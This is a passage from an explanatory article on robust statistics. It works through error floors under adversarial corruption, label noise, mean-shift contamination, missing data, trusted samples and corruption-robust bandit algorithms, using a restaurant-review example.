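| Infinite variance, but finite average of \|X\|^1.5 | ε^(1/3) | 0.37 | Median-of-means |

Their proof for median-of-means shows where √ε comes from. An adversary who changes εn samples corrupts at most εn blocks. With somewhat more than 2εn blocks, the clean ones form a majority, so the median can't be far outside the range of their averages. Each block then has only about 1/(2ε) samples. By Chebyshev's inequality, a clean block's average typically differs from the true mean by at most about σ divided by the square root of the block's size, which is of order σ√ε.

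With lighter tails, median-of-means does better than √ε but not as well as the trimmed mean. Its error floor for sub-Gaussian data is of order ε^(2/3). A rough calculation gives this exponent by balancing two errors. If the uncorrupted distribution is skewed, the median of averages over blocks of m samples differs from the mean by about σ/m. Larger blocks reduce this error, but they let the adversary corrupt a larger share of the blocks, about εm, and move the median by about εm × σ/√m, or ε√m × σ. The two errors are equal when m is about ε^(−2/3), and each is then about ε^(2/3) × σ.

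For finite-variance data, de Juan and Mazuelas give the best achievable error as proportional to √(log(2/δ)/n) + √ε, where n is the number of samples, ε is the fraction corrupted, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. At 5% corruption and δ = 0.05, the two terms are equal at about 74 samples. With more samples than that, the corruption term √ε is larger, and it does not shrink as n grows.

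### Why many dimensions make it harder

Now suppose each review scores the restaurant on d separate qualities, such as food, service and noise. The estimate is a list of d numbers, and its error is the straight-line distance from the true list. If each quality has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, independent of the others, the best achievable error is of order

√(d/n) + ε

according to Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*. The noise term grows with the number of dimensions, but the floor doesn't. This is because the total variation distance between two such Gaussians depends only on how far apart their means are, so at 5% contamination the limit for confusing them is still 0.13σ, whatever the dimension.

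The obvious method is to take the median of each quality separately. Each median can be off by 0.066σ, and the same forged reviews can push all of them at once by giving extreme scores on every quality. By Pythagoras, errors of 0.066σ in d qualities combine into a total error of 0.066σ × √d, which is 0.66σ for a hundred qualities and 6.6σ for ten thousand.

Discarding reviews that lie far from the rest doesn't solve the problem either. In ten thousand dimensions, almost every honest point lies about 100σ from the true mean, because small deviations in every coordinate add up. An adversary can place its 5% of the points at the same distance, all in one direction. None of the forged points is unusually far out, but together they shift the average by 5σ. The textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* notes that the outliers can't be identified individually even when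 they move the mean.

Tukey's median avoids the factor √d by considering the data in every direction. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of any flat boundary through it, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) proves that its error on large Gaussian samples is at most σ × Φ⁻¹(1/2 + 3ε), even when the adversary has seen the data. At 5% corruption, this bound is 0.39σ in any number of dimensions. Chen and colleagues compare the methods by how many forged points each tolerates before its error exceeds the clean-data rate. This number is of order √n for the separate medians and √(nd) for Tukey's median. With 10,000 samples in 100 dimensions, that is about 100 forged points for the separate medians and 1,000 for Tukey's, ignoring constants.

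Computing Tukey's median is NP-hard, so no known method does it in reasonable time for arbitrary data in many dimensions. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) reported that, until recently, every known efficient algorithm for such problems had been very sensitive to outliers in high dimensions.

### Filtering

Forged points that shift the average also increase the variance. If a share ε of the points moves the average by Δ in some direction, those points must lie about Δ/ε away in that direction, which adds about ε × (Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε to the variance along it. In the example above, a shift of 5σ raises the variance in the forged direction from σ² to about 476σ². So if the variance is small in every direction, the shift must be small too. The University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2025) proves a precise version that also allows for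 an adversary who deletes points.

The University of Washington's *Lecture 5* (2025) turns this into an algorithm:

1. Give every point the same weight.
2. Compute the weighted average and find the direction in which the weighted data vary most. This direction is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If the variance in that direction is below a fixed threshold, stop and report the weighted average.
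4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the weighted average along that direction. Multiply its weight by 1 minus its score divided by the highest score, then return to step 2.

In the example, the forged points all lie 95σ from the average along the suspicious direction, so each has a score of about 9,025σ². The honest points' scores average about 26σ². One round removes the forged points entirely and reduces the honest points' total weight by about 0.3%.

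A cleverer adversary can make the separation much less clear, and the algorithm will then discard some honest data, but the proof bounds how much. Whenever the variance exceeds the threshold, the honest points account for less than half the total score, so each round removes more weight from forged points than from honest ones. Since the forged points start with a share ε of the weight, the honest points lose less than ε in total. Each round also reduces at least one point's weight to zero, so the algorithm finishes within 2εn + 1 rounds.

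When the algorithm stops, no direction has a large variance, so the remaining shift is at most of order √ε, with no factor of √d. This matches the floor for finite-variance data. The guarantee requires a sample size of order d/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, and the simplest form of the proof works up to about 13% corruption. An adversary can slow the algorithm down by spreading its points over many perpendicular directions, because the algorithm examines only one direction per round.

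If the covariance of Gaussian data is known, so is the variance of the honest points in each direction, and a filter can act on a much smaller excess variance. The University of Washington's *Lecture 7* (2025) uses this to get much lower error than the √ε version. Its analysis requires the honest points' average to lie within order ε√log(1/ε) of the true mean.

### As corruption approaches one half

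Most of this theory assumes that the corruption fraction stays some fixed distance below one half. Peng and Neykov remove that restriction for Gaussian data and an adversary who reads the sample. Up to constant factors, they find that the smallest achievable mean squared error is the larger of

σ²d / (n(1 − 2ε)) and σ²ε² × log(e / (1 − 2ε))

The noise term behaves as if there were only n(1 − 2ε) samples, so each corrupted sample reduces the effective sample size by two. For this term, ten thousand samples are equivalent to about a thousand clean ones at 45% corruption and about two hundred at 49%. To prove this, Peng and Neykov construct an adversary who changes k samples and leaves every estimator with an average squared error at least half as large as the best possible from n − 2k clean samples.

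The corruption term grows without limit as ε approaches one half, but only logarithmically, so going from 49% to 49.99% corruption roughly doubles it. The noise term increases more near one half, but extra data can still reduce it. At one half, the adversary has enough samples to imitate honest data with a different mean, however far from the true one, and no estimator can identify the genuine half. For higher corruption fractions, researchers instead seek a short list of estimates that includes a good one.

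### How far an accurate estimator must move

An estimator that always outputs "5" is immune to corruption but useless. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) quantifies how much an accurate estimator's output must be able to move under corruption. It defines empirical sensitivity as the furthest an adversary can move the output by changing a fraction η of a typical clean sample. This distance is measured from the estimator's output on the clean sample, whereas ordinary robustness measures distance from the true value.

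The distinction matters when few samples change. Changing one sample moves the median of one-dimensional Gaussian data by at most order 1/n. A standard robustness guarantee allows a movement of order 1/√n, because the median's random error is that large. With ten thousand samples, these bounds are a ten-thousandth and a hundredth of a standard deviation, ignoring constants.

Iverson and colleagues prove that if an estimator achieves the optimal error √(d/n) on clean Gaussian data with σ = 1, its sensitivity is at least of order

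η + √(ηd/n)

The second term arises even if fresh honest samples replace the changed ones, because an accurate estimator varies from sample to sample and must respond when part of the sample changes. This term goes to zero as n grows. The η term arises because the adversary can make data from one mean look like data from another. An accurate estimator must follow the data when the mean shifts, so it also follows them when an adversary imitates a shift, and increasing n does not reduce this error. Some estimator matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, but no one knows how to compute it efficiently.

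### Why heavy tails leave no floor

A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values without any adversary. Statisticians use many of the same estimators for heavy tails and for corruption, but when heavy-tailed noise has a finite mean, the error it causes shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. The extreme values come from the distribution whose mean the analyst wants and occur at the rate that distribution sets, so deviations from the mean average out.

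Median-of-means uses much smaller blocks when it has to guard against corruption. For a million samples, a failure probability of 5%, and one of the settings that de Juan and Mazuelas allow, their formula gives 369 blocks of about 2,700 samples if there is no corruption. The average of each block then has a standard deviation of about 0.02σ. As the sample grows, the number of blocks stays the same and the blocks get larger, so the error goes to zero. With 5% corruption, the formula gives 125,000 blocks of eight samples, and the standard deviation of each block's average is 0.35σ. More data then adds blocks without making them larger. If an analyst prepares for 5% corruption that never happens, the blocks are still small, and if the data are skewed, the median of the block averages will differ slightly from the true mean at every sample size.

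*Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (Cherapanamjeri and Lee, 2024) compares the best possible guarantees for finite-variance data with natural outliers and with adversarial corruption. The guarantees have the same form, but log(1/δ)/n in the heavy-tailed case replaces ε, the fraction of corrupted samples in the adversarial case. If the analyst accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure (δ = 0.001), log(1/δ) is about 7, so the natural outliers do about as much harm as seven forged samples, whether the sample contains ten thousand points or a million.

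On heavy-tailed data, the plain average has a weaker high-confidence guarantee than some other estimators. With ten thousand samples and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the average's error at 0.32σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the data. The better estimators have an error bound of a constant times about 0.026σ.

Cherapanamjeri and Lee also prove that an estimator built to resist adversaries works on heavy-tailed data. Suppose that the estimator uses no internal randomness and that, with 90% probability, the sample is good, meaning that the estimator's answer stays acceptable even after an adversary changes a fixed fraction of the data. Then every dataset within that many changes of a good one also gets an acceptable answer. When the sample size n is large, a sample is almost always that close to a good one, so the chance of failure on clean data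 is exponentially small in n. The converse is false, because some estimators are optimal for heavy-tailed data but fail against an adversary unless an earlier step has removed almost all the harmful outliers.

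## Which kinds of corruption can more samples remove?

The error floors described so far arise because an adversary can make data from one true value look exactly like data from another. This suggests testing any other kind of corruption by asking whether the permitted corruption could produce the same distribution of observations from two different true values. If it could, an error floor of at least half the distance between those values remains. If the adversary can at best bring the two distributions to within a total variation distance γ > 0 of each other, on the order of 1/γ² samples are enough to tell them apart. More data then helps, though the required sample may be impractically large if γ is very small.

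### Random flips

Suppose a software fault reverses each of the restaurant's yes-or-no ratings with probability 5%. If 60% of diners would recommend the place, the fault leaves 57 of those 60 points as 1s and turns 2 of the other 40 points into 1s, so the recorded share is 0.59. With a flip rate η and a true share p,

observed share = η + (1 − 2η)p

The flip rate η determines the whole effect, so a site that knows η can undo the shift by subtracting η from the average rating and dividing by 1 − 2η. In this example, (0.59 − 0.05)/0.9 gives back 0.60. Knowing that forgers wrote 5% of the ratings did not allow this correction, because the forged ratings could be any mix of 0s and 1s.

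Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies the random error, so the site needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many ratings for the same precision. At a 5% flip rate, that is about 23% more. If the site knows only that the flip rate is between 0 and 5%, an observed share of 0.59 fits any true share from 0.59 to 0.60, and more ratings won't narrow that range.

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) analysed the same noise in classification, where the learner must find a rule that sorts inputs into two classes. In their example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers by sight. The official searches travellers' luggage to find out who is a smuggler, but each search has the same probability η, below one half, of giving the wrong answer, independently of the others. This kind of error is called random classification noise. The official has a list of N candidate rules, one of which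 is correct.

A rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers disagrees with a search result in two cases: the rule is wrong and the search is right, or the reverse. So

disagreement rate = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + (1 − 2η)d

The correct rule disagrees with the searches at rate η, and every other rule disagrees more often. The official can therefore choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. To exclude every rule with an error above τ, the sample must be large enough to reveal a gap of (1 − 2η)τ. With a permitted failure probability δ, it is enough to have

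n = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (τ²(1 − 2η)²)

Angluin and Laird's official wants an error of at most 20% with 98% confidence. With a thousand candidate rules, the formula gives 576 searches if every result is correct. A flip rate of 0.2 raises the number to about 1,600 (2.8 times as many), and a flip rate of 0.4 raises it to about 14,400 (25 times as many). At a flip rate of 0.5, the search results carry no information.

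The official doesn't need to know η in advance. Because one rule on the list is correct, the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample is close to η. The review site does need to know the flip rate, because it can't estimate that rate from the average rating. The official's main obstacle is computation. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be intractable even for very simple kinds of rule.

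### Chosen label errors

Under malicious noise, an adversary can choose both the input and the label of each example it controls. Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that if the adversary controls a share η of the examples, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), no matter how many samples or how much computing power it has.

A simplified version of their proof uses only one disputed kind of input. Suppose the site is learning to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and one genuine review in nine calls the food "homely", which could be praise or a complaint. An adversary who controls 10% of the examples makes them all "homely" reviews with the wrong label. Genuine "homely" reviews make up 0.9 × 1/9, or 10%, of the dataset, and so do the forged ones. Whichever meaning is correct, half the "homely" reviews are labelled favourable and half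 unfavourable, so the learner cannot tell which meaning is right. A fixed rule must therefore get every genuine "homely" review wrong under one of the two meanings, which is an error of 1/9, or 11%. Tossing a coin for each "homely" review would only halve this worst-case error.

With random flips at the same 10% rate, nine in ten "homely" reviews would keep the right label, and a majority vote would soon identify it. The adversary does more damage because it can concentrate its errors on one kind of input.

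Kearns and Li also show that, on a large sample, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples keeps the error below about 4η, so the floor is of order η. More data helps a learner whose target error is above the floor, but according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, choosing the rule this way can require a sample size that grows with the inverse square of the gap between the actual noise rate and the highest rate at which the target is achievable.

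Concentrated corruption is especially harmful to small groups. If forgeries make up 1% of a dataset and an adversary places them all in a group that supplies 5% of the records, about a sixth of that group's records are false. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) study learners that must be accurate and also treat two groups equally, for example by giving both the same rate of favourable decisions. They prove that, at any sample size, an adversary can force an amount of unequal treatment inversely proportional to the smaller group's share of the population. In some cases the resulting classifier is as accurate as possible, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the unequal treatment.

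Even random label errors can leave a floor on the error if the learner sees only one class. Suppose the site collects only reviews labelled favourable, and 10% of them are unfavourable reviews mislabelled by accident. If nearly all unfavourable reviews say "homely", these errors add "homely" reviews to the sample just as an adversary would. The learner can't tell whether the word is a rare form of praise or a common complaint. For this case, Kearns and Li derive the same floor of η/(1 − η), assuming the learner knows only an upper bound on the noise rate.

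### Flip rates that vary between inputs

Bounded noise, or Massart noise, lies between random and malicious noise. The adversary chooses a separate flip probability for each kind of input, but none may exceed η_max, which is below one half. For example, the adversary could flip 40% of the labels on "homely" reviews and leave all others unchanged.

More data still removes the error in classification because the adversary has to leave the correct label in the majority for every kind of input. On each input where a wrong rule errs, its rate of disagreement with the labels exceeds the correct rule's by at least 1 − 2η_max. The overall gap is therefore at least (1 − 2η_max)d, and Angluin and Laird's sample-size formula still works with η_max in place of η.

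More samples may not remove the error even when the average flip rate is below one half. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, a and b, both in the positive class. Input a makes up 10% of the data and has a flip rate of 0.6, while b makes up 90% and has a flip rate of 0.48, so the average flip rate is 0.492. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that wrongly excludes a disagrees with only 47.2%, so a larger sample makes the learner more likely to choose the wrong rule.

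*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives error guarantees under a looser condition named after Alexandre Tsybakov. The condition lets the flip rate come arbitrarily close to one half, but only on a small share of inputs.

More samples can remove the effect of the same noise for one purpose but not for another. Suppose the fault at the review site may flip 1s and 0s at different rates, each at most 5%. The majority label for any kind of diner stays the same, so a learner can still find out which kinds tend to recommend the restaurant. But an observed share of 0.59 could come from any true share between about 0.57 (if only 0s flip) and 0.62 (if only 1s flip). The adversary can imitate a change in the true average, so more samples don't remove the error floor when estimating it.

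### Outliers with the same noise as honest data

Suppose diners now give scores on an open-ended scale, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 around the restaurant's mean μ. A share ε of the reviews are about other restaurants and were posted here by mistake, so each of those scores is another restaurant's mean plus the same kind of noise. This is mean-shift contamination, in which an adversary can centre each outlier anywhere but cannot change the noise around that centre.

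Under Huber contamination, the adversary made two Gaussians look identical by filling the gap between their curves with forged data. That gap has a sharp corner where the curves cross. Misplaced reviews can't reproduce the corner, because any mixture of Gaussian curves with the same width is smooth.

More generally, every score can be treated as a centre plus noise, where the centres have a distribution Q that puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on μ. With unlimited data, the analyst would know the distribution of scores exactly and could recover Q by removing the known effect of the noise, a step called deconvolution. If ε is below one half, μ is the only point with more than half of Q's weight, so two different values of μ can never produce the same distribution of scores.

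The sample needed to exploit this can be enormous, because noise blurs fine detail. The characteristic function gives the average position of the data points when the number line is wrapped around a circle, for each frequency, or number of turns per unit of length. For the scores, it equals the characteristic function of Q multiplied by that of the noise. Detecting a small error τ in μ requires a high frequency, so that a distance of τ covers a noticeable part of the circle. But the characteristic function of Gaussian noise shrinks exponentially with the square of the frequency, so the signal soon becomes much smaller than the sampling error, which is of order 1/√n.

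For d separate scores, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, give an efficient algorithm that reaches error τ with roughly

d/τ² + e^(c/τ²)

samples, where c is a constant. It tolerates up to 49% contamination and doesn't need to know the rate. The first term is the usual cost of estimating d numbers from clean data. The second is the cost of deconvolution, and some exponential cost of this kind is unavoidable even in one dimension. Where it dominates, halving the error means raising the sample size to the fourth power, so a task that took a thousand samples would take a trillion.

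*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes other noise distributions. To rule out a candidate that is off by v, the analyst needs a frequency at which v is more than ε away from a whole number of turns and the noise's characteristic function is not close to zero. At frequencies where v is within ε of a whole number of turns, the adversary can cancel the signal. The number of samples needed depends on δ, the size of the noise's characteristic function at the best remaining frequency for the hardest candidate that is off by τ or more. About d/δ² samples suffice under mild technical conditions, and some power of 1/δ is necessary.

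The table shows how the number of samples that suffices in one dimension grows as τ shrinks, with the contamination rate fixed and logarithmic factors omitted.

| Shape of the noise | Samples for error τ |
|---|---|
| Uniform on an interval | 1/τ |
| Laplace (a sharp central peak) | 1/τ⁴ |
| Sum of m uniform variables | 1/τ^(2m) |
| Gaussian | Exponential in 1/τ² |
| Density proportional to (sin πx / πx)² | Impossible below an error of order ε |

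Sharp edges and peaks in the noise distribution make the centre easier to estimate because they persist at high frequencies and mark where it is. The noise in the last row has a characteristic function that is exactly zero beyond a certain frequency, so the data lack the detail needed to tell nearby centres apart. The error floor therefore returns, even though the adversary still can't alter the noise.

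For Gaussian noise, the exponent in the 2026 paper is proportional to (ε/τ)², so the number of samples needed becomes very large only when the target error τ is much smaller than the contamination rate ε. An ordinary robust estimator already reaches an error of order ε, so more data can in principle reduce the error below the Huber floor, but in practice may not reduce it much further. The guarantee also requires the outliers to be real measurements of something else. Someone who enters made-up numbers directly into the database controls the noise as well as the centre, and can recreate the sharp corner.

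### Changes made without seeing the inputs

Regression estimates how a response depends on an input. Suppose the site wants to know how scores fall as waiting times rise. It measures each waiting time wᵢ in standard deviations from the mean and fits a straight line by least squares. If an adversary changes the i-th score by cᵢ, the slope changes by about the average of wᵢcᵢ.

An oblivious adversary chooses the changes without seeing the waiting times. If it lowers 500 of 10,000 scores by five points each, the average score falls by 0.25. The effects on the slope tend to cancel, however, because some of the affected diners waited longer than average and others less. The random waiting times have the same effect as the coin that decided the direction of each change in the earlier calculation for averages. The typical shift in the slope is 5 × √500 / 10,000, or about 0.011. If the adversary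 keeps changing 5% of the scores, this shift shrinks like 1/√n, so more data removes the error in the slope but not the error in the line's height.

If the adversary can read the waiting times, it can lower the scores of the 5% of diners who waited longest. When waiting times are Gaussian, those diners' waits average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. The slope then moves by 0.05 × 5 × 2.06, or about 0.52, at every sample size.

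Least squares works against the oblivious adversary only if the changes are limited in size, since a single enormous change could ruin the fit. Minimising the sum of absolute errors removes that weakness. If waiting times are symmetric around their mean and independent of both the noise and the changes, overestimating the slope raises the expected absolute error exactly as much as underestimating it by the same amount, however large the changes are. The expected error is also a convex function of the slope, so the true slope minimises it. When less than half the scores are corrupted and the rest have Gaussian noise, the true slope is the only minimiser, and the estimate converges to it.

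### Data that an adversary can hide but not alter

*Estimation Beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2024) introduces a model of incomplete data, called realisable contamination, in which the adversary may hide values but not invent them. In its simplest form, each review is kept with a probability that can depend on its score in any way but is never below 1 − ε.

Take Gaussian scores and two possible means a distance τ apart. Near the centre, the two curves have similar heights, and the adversary can make the surviving data match by hiding slightly more reviews where one curve is higher. Further out, the ratio between the curves grows without limit. The adversary can't hide the difference where the ratio exceeds 1/(1 − ε), which happens beyond a distance of

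log(1/(1 − ε)) / τ

from the midpoint, in standard deviations. If ε is 0.5 and the means are 0.25 apart, this point is 2.8 standard deviations out. About 0.3% of scores lie beyond it on each side, so a moderately large sample contains some. If the means are 0.1 apart, the point is 6.9 standard deviations out, and only about two scores in a trillion lie beyond it on each side.

This explains why Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, find that reaching an error of τ in d dimensions takes roughly d × e^(1/τ²) samples for a fixed ε. They also give evidence that efficient algorithms need far more, roughly d^(1/τ²). Taken at face value, these formulas give about 5,500 and 100 million samples for a hundred dimensions and an error of 0.5. For regression, where missingness may depend on both the input and the response, they find no such gap, as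 a simple efficient method comes close to the best possible error.

The method relies on knowing how quickly the tails of the honest data should thin out. If the analyst assumes only that the variance is finite, the tails could have almost any shape, and Ma and colleagues show that an error floor remains. This floor is lower than the one for arbitrary corruption. When ε is 5% and the only missing data are those the adversary hides, the floor is about 0.05σ, compared with 0.23σ for arbitrary corruption, ignoring constant factors. Yes-or-no answers have no tails, so the model gives no way to remove the bias in the election and vaccine surveys.

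The lower limit on each score's chance of surviving is also essential. A competitor who deletes the highest 5% of scores adds no false scores, but the deleted scores have no chance of surviving, and they are the data needed to detect the deletion.

### Outliers that stay far away

All these results assume a suitable estimator, but a standard robust estimator may be inconsistent even when a consistent one exists. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, compare several M-estimators, which choose the value that minimises a total penalty for the distances to the data points. For the median and Huber's estimator, the penalty keeps rising with distance, so even distant points influence the estimate. For Tukey's estimator (a different method from Tukey's median), the penalty levels off beyond a cutoff, so points further away have no influence.

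Suppose a fixed fraction of the data are outliers just above the largest uncorrupted value. The largest value in a Gaussian sample slowly increases as the sample grows, so the outliers move outwards too. The median and Huber's estimator still converge on the wrong value, because the outliers are all on the same side. Tukey's estimator converges on the true value, because the outliers eventually pass the cutoff. With the usual cutoff and a correct estimate of the spread, it needs slightly more than half the data to be uncorrupted, about 53% for Gaussian data.

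An adversary has no reason to keep its forgeries outside the range of the honest data. The lower bound for Gaussian data applies to every estimator, including Tukey's, and the forgeries that achieve it lie among the honest points. The assumption that corrupted points fall outside the honest range is more plausible for accidents such as a misplaced decimal point.

Klooster and Nielsen also find that the usual robust measures of spread are inconsistent. One of these is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the data from their median, multiplied by a constant. If 5% of a Gaussian sample lies far out on one side, the median absolute deviation overstates the standard deviation of the uncorrupted data by about 6% at every sample size. Tukey's estimator can still converge on the right centre, but a confidence interval that relies on this measure of spread won't have its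 stated coverage.

### Trusted samples and cleaner sources

When the adversary can imitate a change in the true value, the analyst needs information from outside the corrupted data. The review site's simplest source is a small sample that it checks itself.

In the database of a million ratings, a competitor has overwritten 5% with 0s, lowering the average from 0.60 to 0.57. The site could ignore the database and average verified answers from randomly chosen diners, but it would need 2,400 diners for a standard error of one percentage point. A better method is to pick records at random, ask the diners what they answered, and average the differences between their answers and the recorded ratings. Only 3% of the records are wrong, so the differences vary much less than the answers do, and about 290 checks give the same precision. Adding the average difference, about 0.03, to 0.57 corrects the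 estimate.

The large database is biased, but it is still useful here because it removes nearly all the sampling noise and leaves only the bias to measure. The precision of the correction depends on the number of checks, so adding another million unverified ratings would hardly help. The correction works only if the adversary can't influence the diners' verified answers or predict which records the site will check. If it could predict them, it could leave those records alone and the site would find no errors.

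A trusted sample can also help when most of the data are false, a setting usually called semi-verified learning. This setting is closely related to methods that produce a short list of candidate estimates when honest data are in the minority, since a small trusted sample can help pick the right candidate. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade note in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) that in typical results the final error depends on the honest share of the large dataset and does not keep falling as the trusted sample grows.

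Their own results concern data from sources of differing reliability, where the analyst knows the probability that each sample is corrupt. For values within a fixed range, the smallest achievable mean squared error is, up to a constant factor and in units of the squared range, the minimum over all thresholds t of

1/N(t) + t²

where N(t) is the number of samples with a corruption rate of at most t. The first term is noise and the second is the squared bias that an adversary can cause. An analyst can achieve this by choosing the best threshold, discarding every sample with a higher corruption rate, and averaging the rest.

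Suppose the site has 1,000 ratings from verified customers with a 1% corruption rate, 10,000 from registered users with a 5% rate, and a million anonymous ones with a 20% rate. The table applies the formula to these numbers.

| Ratings used | Noise term | Bias term | Root of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified only | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.033 |
| Verified and registered | 0.00009 | 0.0025 | 0.051 |
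| All | 0.000001 | 0.04 | 0.200 |

The site does best using only the thousand verified ratings. If it had only a hundred verified ratings, the square root of the total for that group would be about 0.10, and adding the registered users' ratings would be worthwhile. The anonymous ratings would still be too corrupt to use.

If every sample has the same corruption rate, the bias term never shrinks, so the error has the familiar floor. The floor disappears if the rates are instead spread evenly between 0 and one half, even though the average rate is 25%, because a growing sample contains more and more data that are almost clean. The best threshold for keeping a sample and the resulting error both fall like 1/n^(1/3). From a million samples, the analyst would keep about 12,600, all with corruption rates below 0.63%, for an error of about 0.011.

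The analyst only needs estimates of the rates that are within a constant factor. The adversary may read the honest data before choosing its forgeries, but it must not corrupt a source more often than the analyst believes. If the competitor can create accounts that pass as verified customers, it can place its forgeries in the group the formula weights most heavily.

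## Does it matter when the corruption arrives?

For a one-off average, it doesn't: C units of corruption shift the average of n ratings by at most C/n whether they come first or last. Timing becomes decisive when the learner uses early data to choose what to sample next, because a few false readings at the start can stop it from collecting the data that would correct them. (Whether the order of poisoned documents matters when training a language model is a separate question.)

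### Choosing between two restaurants

Suppose the review site now recommends one of two restaurants to each visitor, who reports a 1 for a good meal and a 0 for a bad one. The site gets no rating from that visitor for the other restaurant. This is a stochastic bandit problem, in which the restaurants are the arms and each gives random rewards with a fixed but unknown mean. The gap, Δ, is the best arm's mean minus another arm's mean. Regret is the reward the learner loses compared with always picking the best arm, so each visit to a worse restaurant adds Δ to the regret.

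Active arm elimination is a standard method for such problems. With T rounds in total, it works as follows:

1. Pick each remaining arm in turn.
2. After n picks of an arm, draw a confidence interval that extends √(log T / n) on either side of its average reward.
3. If one arm's whole interval lies below another's, drop the lower arm for good.
4. When only one arm remains, pick it in every remaining round.

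The logarithm makes the intervals wide enough to remain reliable over the entire run. If the data are clean and rewards lie between 0 and 1, any given interval has at most a 2/T² chance of missing the true mean, by Hoeffding's inequality. A miss is therefore very unlikely even over a million rounds.

Suppose the two restaurants have means of 0.6 and 0.5, and the site has a million visitors. After n visits to each restaurant, the intervals separate if the difference between the averages exceeds the sum of the two widths, 2√(13.8/n), where 13.8 is approximately the natural logarithm of a million. With clean data, the difference is about 0.1, so the site drops the worse restaurant after about 5,500 visits to each and loses about 550 good meals in total.

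Now a competitor turns every early report on the better restaurant into a 0. That restaurant's average is 0 and the other's is about 0.5, so the site drops the better one as soon as

0.5 > 2√(13.8/n), or n > 221

About 60% of those roughly 221 reports would have been 1s, so the competitor has made about 133 units of corruption. It can then stop, and the site will still send nearly all remaining visitors to the worse restaurant, losing 0.1 good meals per visitor, or about 100,000 in total. If the competitor had spread the same 133 units over a million ratings that the site collected passively, it would have shifted their average by about 0.00013, roughly a quarter of the standard error.

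These figures use expected values. Random variation in the other restaurant's ratings can shift the elimination by a few dozen visits, and the attack would need somewhat more corruption under the more cautious intervals that theorists use. A competitor that also faked good reports for the worse restaurant would need only about 62 units.

The same attack takes more corruption if it comes later. If the competitor waits until each restaurant has had a thousand visits, it has to outweigh a thousand honest reports, which requires about 500 units. If it waits until the site has dropped the worse restaurant, no amount of corruption will change the recommendations.

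A longer run makes the early attack more damaging. With a billion visitors instead of a million, the intervals are slightly wider and the attack needs about 200 units of corruption, but the loss rises to about 100 million. In general, the necessary corruption grows like log T and the loss grows like T. If the corruption in a plain average grew this slowly, its effect would shrink toward zero as T increased.

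### Wider intervals, fewer looks and parallel copies

Lykouris and colleagues repair active arm elimination in three stages. The simplest repair assumes the learner knows an upper limit C on the total corruption. The learner adds C/n, the most that corruption can shift an average of n samples, to the width of each interval. The widened intervals still contain the true means, so the learner doesn't drop the best arm.

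The table applies this to the two restaurants, with C = 133.

| Interval width | Corruption | Visits before the site drops the worse restaurant | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(log T / n) | None | 5,500 | 550 |
| √(log T / n) | 133 units at the start | Never drops it | 100,000 |
| √(log T / n) + 133/n | None | 10,100 | 1,010 |
| √(log T / n) + 133/n | 133 units at the start | 12,200 | 1,220 |

Widening the intervals prevents nearly all of the damage. However, the learner can separate two arms only once the extra width has shrunk to a fraction of the gap between them, which takes on the order of C/Δ picks of the worse arm. Each of those picks adds Δ to the regret, so the widening adds regret of order C for every worse arm. The learner incurs most of this regret even without corruption, as the third row shows.

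The second repair avoids that drawback by running two copies of the elimination algorithm, which keep separate averages. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner picks one that the slow copy has not dropped.

The adversary can't know in advance which copy the learner will use, so it can't target the slow one. Of the adversary's C units of corruption, about one reaches the slow copy on average, and with 99% probability at most 7.6 do. A small fixed addition to the slow copy's intervals accounts for this corruption, so its decisions are almost as reliable as with clean data.

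Subsampling works here because the total corruption is limited and the slow copy needs only about log T/Δ² samples from each arm. It would not reduce the error in an average with a fixed fraction of corrupted samples, because a random subset contains about the same fraction.

The slow copy takes a long time to collect those samples, and meanwhile the fast copy may be picking the wrong arm. In the restaurant example, the slow copy needs at least 11,000 rounds and gets one in every 133, so it would finish after about 1.5 million rounds, but the site has only a million visitors. With a hundred million visitors, the repair would limit the loss to about 300,000, compared with 10 million for the unprotected site.

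The first two repairs require a value for C, but the third does not. It runs about log₂T copies of the algorithm, or 20 for a million rounds. In each round it uses copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each copy receives about half as much corruption as the one before and takes twice as long to reach a decision. Whatever the value of C, some copy is slow enough to be exposed to only about one unit of corruption. For 133 units, that is the eighth copy, which runs about once in 256 rounds. When a copy drops an arm, all the faster copies drop it too. The fastest copy gives a quick provisional answer, and the slower copies correct it if necessary.

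### Loss proportional to C instead of C/Δ

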